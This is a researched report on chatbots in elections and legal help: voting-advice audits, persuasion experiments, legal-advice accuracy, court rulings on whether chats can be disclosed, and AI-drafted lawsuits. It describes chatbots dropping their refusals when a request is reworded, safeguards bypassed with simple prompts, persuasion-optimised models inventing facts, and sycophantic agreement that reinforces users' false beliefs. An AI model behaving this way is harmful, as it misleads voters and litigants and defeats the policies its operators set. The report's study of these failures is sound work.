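NPR tested Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by posing as three voters in New York State: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared most about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in the west of the state who opposed gun regulation. Each chatbot got the same prompts, which covered races from governor down to state assembly. All five declined to recommend anyone at first. NPR then wrote that the liberal voter was in a hurry and wanted a list of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion, and Claude named one candidate per race. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had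 given lists to both the liberal and the conservative.

Tim Chambers, who reviewed the transcripts, calls these "leaky refusals": a chatbot first says it can't tell people how to vote, then gives names in response to a slightly different request. NPR's test is small, and its follow-up question was easier than the original. Which candidate is furthest left on abortion is a factual question that a political scientist could answer without endorsing anybody. The bigger problem is that a list with one name per race doesn't show the runner-up, the size of the gap or any missing positions, all of which a voting advice application normally would.

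Yale University researchers observed about 2,500 adults from 35 states with Senate races as they used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini during October 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. All of them already used a chatbot at least once a week. Most asked for basic facts, such as who was running, but 36% asked for help in choosing. When users asked for a pick without revealing their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. Gemini therefore did not always show the restraint it had shown with NPR. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate or slanted, or whether they changed anyone's vote.

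Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy got a very different number for ChatGPT. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. In one question, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked which Senate candidate to choose in Texas. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions like this.

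The gap between 0.3% and 79% is too wide to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is the length of the conversation. The Princeton question was a single message that gave one priority, while Yale's participants talked as they normally would and could explain their views over several turns. NPR also needed more than one prompt to get a recommendation. The two teams may also have defined "recommendation" differently, and ChatGPT may have become stricter as election day approached. In any case, an audit that sends only one question will miss most of the recommendations that people get.

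About a week after the election, the Princeton team repeated the test with 167 people and put the questions in the past tense. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (Princeton CITP, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to questions seeking voting advice had cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense made the difference. Either way, ChatGPT's restraint seems to have depended on an upcoming vote, so it might not extend to someone forming an opinion of a senator a year before the next election.

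### Choosing and framing the facts

Even when ChatGPT didn't name a candidate, its answers depended somewhat on who was asking. The Princeton team sent each question four times per person, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which weren't told which answers had used memory, then rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the scale. They were at least a point closer to that party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

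The average effect is small, and in the repeat after the election it was slightly smaller and no longer statistically clear. But users can't easily detect it. Princeton CITP found no meaningful difference in the political leaning of the sites ChatGPT cited, or in how positively it described each candidate, so the shift seems to come from emphasis. For example, ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first in 56% of its answers to Democratic users with memory off and 48% with it on. Answers with and without memory differed most on local election news. Batista told NPR that voters should hide their preferences when writing prompts and use incognito mode. This should reduce the pull towards their own side, but it also removes the information a chatbot needs to match them with a candidate.

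A chatbot that searches the web can also tilt its answer through what it looks up. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, required two models to pick one candidate in each of nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Parikh found that the OpenAI model searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, which in the matching formula means that they used different questions. The OpenAI model also searched more often for the Democrat and sometimes overlooked the Republican opponent.

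OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a name, and that the consumer app declines to answer the same question. This is a fair objection to reading the 97% as the share of ChatGPT users who are told to vote Democratic. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards and that the answers then largely matched his earlier results. The finding about search terms is more important, because the choice of terms can shape an answer even when it recommends nobody.

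A chatbot's answers about policies, its arguments and its choice of candidates can apparently lean in different directions, so the evidence doesn't support predicting its advice from one overall leaning. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had several models take a Danish newspaper's candidate test, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of them, including the model behind Gemini, landed at the centre or to the left of it. Yet in Germany Gemini recommended the far right too often. Grok reliably picked Republicans for Convovo, but in a test that Digital Trends describes, it presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. It still leaned further right in that test than the other major chatbots.

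Chatbots may change people's opinions through framing, even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In a Yale experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events ended up with more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia summaries, even though GPT-4o's were factually accurate. This description comes from Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote his overview with ChatGPT's help and gives no effect size. The result is plausible, since any summary includes some facts and omits others, but it concerns history and not candidates. The University of Washington study that GeekWire covers used chatbots with a deliberate political bias, and these shifted the views of both Democrats and Republicans.

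### What happens when chatbots try to persuade

Two papers published together in December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change people's views when it is instructed to persuade them. David Rand of Cornell University was a senior author of both.

The paper in *Nature* covered national elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants first said how likely they were to vote for each of two leading candidates. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. After the conversation, participants rated the candidates again.

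*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study of 2,306 people in the United States about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Chatbots that argued for a participant's preferred candidate slightly strengthened existing views. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots shifted opposing voters by about 10 points, an effect Rand called "shockingly large".

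Most people moved a little and stayed on the same side, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one in 25 Americans switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, as did about one in ten people in Canada and Poland. The American figure combines one in 21 for the Harris chatbot with one in 35 for the Trump chatbot (Wilkins, *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*). The effect on likely Trump voters was roughly four times that of the television ads researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Attention may explain part of this difference, since people in an experiment have to read and reply, while people who see an ad can leave the room.

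The *Science* paper examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of more than 700 political issues. The experiment measured opinions on policies, not support for candidates. Larger models were more persuasive, but instructing a model to use as many facts as possible and giving it extra training to persuade each mattered more than size. The model most heavily optimised for persuasion moved opponents by 25 percentage points. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the participant added only a little. This eases the common fear that a chatbot would study a person's weaknesses and exploit them, but it also means that someone could use a chatbot to persuade people without having their personal data.

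Facts also made the chatbots more persuasive in the election experiments. Discussing policy persuaded people more than discussing a candidate's personality, and the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. Waldron mentions another experiment in which AI-written arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert was writing. So people seem to respond to the content of the arguments and not to any special authority of machines.

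AEI, a think tank in Washington, notes that dense factual claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate. Most of the claims were accurate, but in the *Science* experiments the more persuasive models were less accurate. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of real ones and makes some up. In all three countries of the *Nature* study, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports Rand's explanation that the models reproduce patterns in their training data, and that right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate.

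Rand also points out that accurate claims can mislead by omission, so better accuracy wouldn't remove the problem. People in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues learned even from one-sided chatbots, so a voter can come away better informed and still be swayed toward one side.

Rand told AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. If a third also remained among likely Trump voters, their 3.9-point shift would have shrunk to about 1.3 points. Most studies of political persuasion find no lasting effect, but nobody in the American experiment had to keep a new opinion through the last two months of a campaign and then act on it.

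### From the experiments to a real election

The effects measured in these experiments may differ from those in a real election. The researchers recruited participants on online gig-work platforms and told them in advance that they would be talking to an AI. In the *Nature* study, participants also knew that it would try to persuade them. This could have put them on their guard, in which case the results understate the effect, or led them to report the change they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also reported only how they intended to vote, and Rand told AFP that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

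The participants also could not choose their chatbot and had little choice about listening to it. In a campaign, voters have to start a conversation with a partisan chatbot and stay in it, which Rand considers a high bar. Those who do will often already agree with the chatbot, and participants who already agreed changed their views only slightly. The general-purpose chatbots that people choose to use are not instructed to win votes for anyone. OpenAI's election policy, for instance, describes ChatGPT as designed not to nudge users by concealing relevant facts. But Rand, quoted by Wilkins, warns about a company putting "a thumb on the scale". A company can change its chatbot's instructions, and users would probably not notice.

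Convovo's results suggest that some chatbots on the market lean in opposite directions, but their effects would cancel out only if the two sides had similar numbers of users and were similarly persuasive. In the American experiment, the Harris chatbot was more than twice as effective with opponents as the Trump chatbot, so equal exposure to both would not have balanced out. Even if the effects did balance overall, a voter who consults only one chatbot could still be swayed by it. If conservatives choose Grok and liberals choose ChatGPT, the overall balance might stay the same while both groups become more certain. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, told NPR that he checks one chatbot's information against another's. Batista thinks this is better than asking the same model twice but has seen no evidence that it works.

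By a rough calculation, about 0.3% of American adults would have changed sides if all of the 8% who used chatbots for election information had used one that argued as hard as those in the *Nature* study, and one in 25 of them had switched. That would be enough to decide a very close race, but not to affect most races. The estimate is too high for 2026 because it assumes that all the chatbots favoured the same side, that nobody switched back before election day and that all of these people voted. It would be too low if many more people used chatbots for election information, or if chatbots had more influence in races where voters know less.

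There is some reason to expect chatbots to have more influence when voters don't already know the candidates. The effect was smallest in the experiment on Trump and Harris, about whom almost every American already had an opinion. Someone with no opinion of two candidates for county commission has little basis for questioning a chatbot's confident comparison of them. The large persuasion experiments have so far used national leaders and issues, so a local race would be the natural next test.

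### Help or endorsement?

Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center argues that a chatbot should not recommend candidates but can inform voters, as long as it explains the candidates' positions evenly and shows its sources. Similarly, OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even if users explicitly asked. Much of the public also seems wary of such advice. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

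One argument for letting chatbots give voting advice is that voting advice applications have recommended parties for two decades without much scandal. On this view, comparing candidates' positions with criteria the voter supplies is a service, much like sorting flights by price. ChatGPT told Adam Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Atkinson and Saproza ask whether companies should restrict such advice at all, given that it helped the least informed voters most. But they also worry that without a visible method, chatbots could nudge people towards the "right" parties while appearing neutral.

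Both sides have a point, because "matching" covers different kinds of request. A voter who states a position on rent control, says how much it matters, and asks which candidate shares it wants a comparison that anyone could check. But if a voter says "I care most about my cost of living," a chatbot can choose a candidate only by judging whose policies would work, because nearly every candidate promises to lower the cost of living. That judgment is a political opinion, even if the answer calls it a match. After the election, ChatGPT answered a question about corporate corruption in the Texas race by calling the Democrat, James Talarico, the closest match, though it would be hard to say which of the voter's views it had matched. The table that followed listed only his positions.

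The Yale researchers note that in a long conversation, the chatbot's questions influence what users reveal about themselves, and therefore which candidate fits. The chatbot thus helps to choose the criteria even when the voter supplies all of them and answers honestly. For example, a chatbot that asks about abortion and healthcare will build a different profile of the same person than one that asks about crime and taxes.

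If a chatbot always refused to recommend a candidate, it would avoid these problems, but voters would then fall back on a party label or a familiar name, or leave that part of the ballot blank. Refusing at first and giving in when asked again seems worse than either refusing every time or recommending a candidate and showing how the candidates were scored, because only voters who persist get a recommendation, and they don't see the scoring behind it.

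## Using a chatbot to understand a legal problem

Rights over a deposit, a job or a debt mostly have no effect until the person who holds them complains, and many people never do. In a 1980–81 article on how disputes arise, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has harmed them. In "blaming", they hold someone responsible. In "claiming", they ask that person for a remedy, and if the other side refuses, there is a dispute. People drop out at every step, so courts hear about only a small share of the injuries they could have dealt with.

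### One tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant in Glasgow moves out of a rented flat, and her landlord keeps the whole £900 deposit and writes that it went on repainting and cleaning. She may assume this is a normal cost of moving. If she asks a chatbot, she can learn that landlords generally can't charge tenants for ordinary wear, which gives her a name for what happened. But her landlord also never lodged the deposit with an approved scheme, which Scottish landlords must do within 30 working days of the start of a tenancy. She won't mention this to the chatbot because she has never heard of the scheme, whereas a housing adviser would ask about it almost at once.

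It can be hard to tell who is to blame for a legal problem. Suppose a tenant loses part of her deposit over a stained wall. The letting agent took the money, the landlord ordered the repainting, and a flatmate who left in the spring made the stain. The chatbot has only the tenant's version. If she writes that her landlord is stealing from her, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may never bring up the flatmate, and she may make an accusation that the landlord's photographs contradict. A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and accept the landlord's list of deductions without question.

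To claim, she needs to know where to apply, for how much and by when. A Scottish tribunal can order a landlord who failed to lodge a deposit to pay the tenant up to three times its value, which is £2,700 in her case. She has to apply within three months of the end of the tenancy. In England a similar claim goes to the county court, and the time limit is normally six years. Far more people rent in England, so a chatbot is likely to find more pages about English rules. If it gives her the English time limit and she waits until the new year, she can still ask for her £900 deposit but can no longer claim the £2,700.

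### What people ask

The best evidence on real use comes from a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, carried out between December 2025 and January 2026 by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although disputes were about equally common at all ages.

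Seventy-seven people shared their conversations, which covered faulty goods, evictions, dismissal, discrimination, debt, family law and medical negligence. Most of the problems fell outside legal aid, the public funding for lawyers. One query listed in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit", could have come from the Glasgow tenant.

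People most often asked directly about their rights or about procedure, but many wanted something else. One person pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another was checking up on a solicitor who had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a home they had left months before, and they wanted a script for the phone call. Others asked the chatbot to make a complaint more forceful or friendlier, and some wrote that they were frightened of going to court.

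Nearly all of these people had already recognised a problem and knew whom they blamed, partly because the survey followed up only people who reported a legal dispute. A tenant who took the loss of her deposit for granted would not have reported one. The survey therefore can't show how often a chatbot helps people recognise that they have been wronged, or persuades them that they haven't.

Only 6%, about 14 people, used a chatbot and nothing else. Chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities, or to a legal helpline. The survey results could mean that chatbots are replacing some solicitors, or that younger people with smaller disputes can't afford a solicitor and try everything that is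 free.

The 16.3% is probably too high for the UK as a whole. JUSTICE recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity but not for familiarity with technology. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 93% of 2,002 people surveyed through Prolific in December 2025 had used a chatbot, and cites an Ipsos study for the BBC that put the national figure at 58%. People also chose which conversations to hand over, so the 77 may not be typical even of this group. JUSTICE leaves the quality of the chatbots' replies, and what people did with them, to later research.

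### How lay people judge the advice

In Enock and Margetts's survey, between 63% and 70% of people trusted chatbots at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including legal matters. They trusted experts more on most subjects, but that preference may depend on knowing which advice came from the expert.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared brief answers from three specialist lawyers and GPT-4o to 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in a British legal advice forum on Reddit. Each participant read all 18 questions, half with a lawyer's answer and half with GPT-4o's, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

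| Experiment | Mean rating, GPT-4o | Mean rating, lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it. When they did know, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether each text came from GPT-4o or a lawyer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

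GPT-4o's modest lead over the lawyers seems less important than the high ratings for both. People felt fairly ready to act on a single paragraph about a driving offence or a demolition, whether GPT-4o or a lawyer had written it. However, they had nothing at stake, and a lawyer would rarely send a client only one paragraph. GPT-4o's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but a readability index rated them harder to read, so ease of reading doesn't explain its lead. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality.

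The experiments did not test accuracy, but some of the published answers show why it matters. One questioner, who was putting up a metal fence, wrote that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that limits on colour or material apply only in special cases such as conservation areas and listed buildings. If the questioner had followed GPT-4o's advice, they might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

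### Where the answers go wrong

In the fence example, GPT-4o accepted the questioner's premise that the council had the power it was using. Another questioner's father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". No British Act has that name, but GPT-4o repeated the name and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 is about breaking local traffic orders. Chatbots can invent sections and cases in much the same way, because a language model produces likely text and a made-up citation can look as likely as a real one. Readers can at least look up a citation, though people without legal training often don't know where.

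When a chatbot agrees with the user's own account, its answer is harder to check. One participant in the JUSTICE study described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. JUSTICE cites evidence that making chatbots warm and friendly makes them more likely to reinforce false beliefs. It also cites evidence that the users who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers, which matters here because people in legal trouble often sound vulnerable.

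In the most recent test, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took 65 American court cases in which someone without a licence had unlawfully given legal help on immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure or family law. They rewrote each case from the point of view of the person who had needed help, then put these scenarios to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. In 58.4% of the 26,910 responses, the model did work that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models did this more often and recommended lawyers less often. The percentage measures how often chatbots gave advice on a person's own case, whether the advice was good or bad.

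Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their main complaint was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, not that they invented cases. In immigration conversations, the chatbots suggested ways to get legal status without asking enough about the person, and some of the steps they suggested would have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. At other times, the chatbots asked for sensitive information they didn't need.

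A chatbot that doesn't ask for missing facts has to assume them, often including where the user is. When Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, its answer began by assuming that the user was in California. (The researchers were at Berkeley, so the model may have had some basis for this.) A user can easily correct a stated assumption, but the Glasgow tenant would find it harder to correct an answer that applied English law without mentioning England. Getting the country right may not be enough. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*, which summarises a webinar for American state courts, notes that divisions in the same courthouse may handle identical filings differently.

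Missed deadlines usually result from one of these other faults. The time limit depends on the place, the type of claim and the date of the event, and a person who asks "Can I get my deposit back?" hasn't asked about time limits.

Forty conversations are enough to show that these faults occur, but too few to show how often. The scenarios also leave out benefits and three of the most common subjects in the JUSTICE conversations: consumer, tenancy and employment disputes. Developers may have little obligation to collect the missing evidence. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that the EU's AI Act requires testing and risk assessment for tools that judges use, but does not class a citizen's legal consultation with a chatbot as high-risk.

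Chatbots do much better on tests of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the next three got about 86%. On 737 written-answer questions, an automatic measure of correctness gave these four models between 0.39 and 0.45 out of 1. Measures of this kind also mark down true statements that the reference answer leaves out, so these scores don't mean that most of the answers were wrong. But as with the multiple-choice tests on news, the 90% is a poor guide to what a real user would get, and a test question also states facts that the tenant would leave out.

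### Whether the other side can read the chat

In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. If a tenant tells her lawyer that she burned the carpet, her landlord normally can't make either of them reveal what she said. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In 2026, American courts began to decide whether either protection covers a conversation with a chatbot.

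Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned that he was under investigation. He did this on his own initiative and later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the chats. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents.

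Claude is not a lawyer, and for Rakoff that alone ruled out privilege. He also found that the chats weren't confidential, because users accept a privacy policy that lets Anthropic train on their conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, he held that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, since his lawyers hadn't told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought this last point might be a closer call. It also looks like the one most likely to weaken, because Claude's disclaimer referred users to a qualified attorney, and Escher and colleagues found such referrals less often in newer models.

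In the judge's view, the chats weren't work product either, because Heppner had prepared them without direction from his lawyers and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Under the ruling, sending a chat to a lawyer afterwards doesn't make it privileged, and typing a lawyer's advice into a chatbot gives up the privilege in that advice.

Six weeks later Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, reached a different result in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. Braswell held that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party or by the party's lawyer. She said Heppner's case differed because it was criminal and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas Morgan was his own advocate. She still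 required Morgan to name the tool and barred him from putting the company's confidential documents into mainstream chatbots.

The judges also disagree in ways that the facts of their cases don't explain. Rakoff reasoned that the privacy policy ended any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Braswell answered that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up their privacy. In her view, people normally lose work-product protection by showing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and using a chatbot does neither. Rakoff also rejected an earlier civil decision that had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction, so he might have ruled against Morgan too.

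Other civil courts have mostly sided with Braswell. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey, counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months and calls Heppner's case the outlier. In another, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge treated a self-represented woman's chats as her own "thought process", according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. Another court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT records. No appeals court had ruled when Baker Donelson wrote, so none of these decisions binds other courts.

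Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) stresses that the rulings protecting AI chats concern work product, not attorney–client privilege. This could matter a good deal to an American tenant, because work product covers only what people prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. Her first chats, when she is still finding out whether anything is wrong, could be the least protected, and she may well mention facts in them that hurt her case, such as a burn in the carpet. She may also have to keep those chats. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that courts generally treat chat logs like any other electronic records, which a party must preserve when litigation requires it.

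Conversations with friends and posts on Reddit aren't privileged either. But a chatbot conversation leaves a complete written record, and people may tell a chatbot things they would not post in public.

### Compared with having no help

Escher and colleagues consider it unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help at all. Speakers at a webinar summarised by Cyberjustice Laboratory were a little more hopeful. They said AI is "probably" better than Reddit or a well-meaning "Aunt Helen", but warned that a chatbot's confidence makes bad information more convincing.

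Whether the chatbot helps or harms the Glasgow tenant depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose it correctly tells her that she can dispute the deductions and that her landlord should have lodged the deposit, but gives her the English time limit. She gets her £900 back but misses the deadline to claim up to £2,700. If she would otherwise have done nothing, she is £900 better off, because she would never have heard of the larger claim. If she would otherwise have rung a housing adviser who knew the Scottish limit, the chatbot may have cost her up to £2,700.

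Most current users probably had another source of help. In the JUSTICE survey, 94% of users did, and users were more likely than non-users to be young, male and employed. Those who gain most are probably the people who can use a chatbot's explanation to ask an advice centre a better question, since someone there can catch the error about Scotland.

Doing nothing is also sometimes safer than acting on bad advice. A migrant who files the wrong application may alert the authorities and be unable to withdraw it. The tenant, by contrast, loses little by asking for her deposit back, because the landlord can only refuse.

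## What happens when people take AI-drafted claims to court

If the other side refuses to pay, the next step is usually a court or tribunal. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of a homeowner in Arkansas who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel her bathroom and got nothing for it. If she can't afford a lawyer for a dispute of that size, she has to drop the matter or file the case herself. A chatbot can now write her a petition that needs only minor changes.

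The later stages are still difficult. She has to deliver the papers to the contractor as the court requires, prove what he promised, answer his version of events and, if she wins, get him to pay. A chatbot can explain each step, but it can't find a lost receipt or testify that he never did the work.

### Why cheaper drafting changes who sues

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, assume that people sue when the expected payoff exceeds the cost, including their own effort. For example, a borrower with a $2,000 claim under a federal consumer law and a 30% chance of winning has an expected payoff of $600. The federal filing fee is $405. If drafting takes her 40 hours and she values her time at $15 an hour, the total cost is $1,005 and she doesn't sue. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to four hours, the total falls to $465 and suing makes sense.

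This sum leaves out the work that comes after filing, and it depends on an honest estimate of her chances. If they are really 10%, the claim is worth only $200 and she loses $265 on average by filing. Miami Law & AI Lab director Or Cohen-Sasson argues in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI removes two filters on weak cases: the labour of drafting and the lawyer who told people their case was weak. Chatbots tend to agree with them instead.

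Before AI, the cost of bringing a claim kept out good claims as well as weak ones. Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that AI could give many more people access to the courts and thereby make it harder for the courts to deliver justice.

### The rise in self-represented cases

Shah and Levy analysed more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% involved a self-represented ("pro se") litigant, meaning someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests, but does not prove, that most of the additional self-represented litigants would not otherwise have sued.

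Almost all of the growth came from people bringing cases. The number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

The growth was also largely in formulaic types of case. Shah and Levy split 86 case types into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The simple group included civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the complex group included patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. This fits the idea that AI helps most where a case starts with a well-organised story, but almost anything that leads more people to go without a lawyer would probably show up first in the types of case where many already did.

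Vermont offers more direct evidence of AI's role. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. Online communities shared instructions for these suits, and the writer of one widely read Reddit guide used Microsoft Copilot for the first draft and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it. The Vermont cases show how AI can lead to lawsuits, but they account for less than half a percentage point of the national share, too little to explain the national rise.

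### What the 158% figure measures

Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries. A docket is a court's running list of the events in a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearings. For the 54 of 94 federal district courts with full data, they calculated the total number of entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases. For cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, that total was 158% above the pre-AI average.

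Total entries grew because there were more cases and more entries per case. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that docket entries during these cases' first six months more than doubled, which readers could easily take to mean entries per case. AI Directory, summarising a Financial Times report, describes an increase in paperwork per AI-assisted case, but the docket data don't show which cases involved AI. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, possibly because lawyers use AI too.

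### Whether AI caused the increase

To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between about 13% and 24%.

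The sample over-represents complaints by lawyers because it comes from an archive to which mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented people. It also objects that AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, especially by people who aren't native English speakers, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which answers much of this. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so they are a weaker test of how the detector treats lay writing.

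AI text may be more common in state courts, which hear most American cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study that used detectors calibrated for legal documents to examine civil suits in two California counties. More than a third of the suits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of AI writing.

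This evidence does not establish that AI caused the extra lawsuits, since people who would have sued anyway can also use AI to draft. Chatbots became available across the country at once, so researchers cannot compare courts with and without them. Shah and Levy therefore present their findings as descriptive. Georgetown Law proposes two other causes: growing household debt, and the federal government's retreat in 2025 from enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves.

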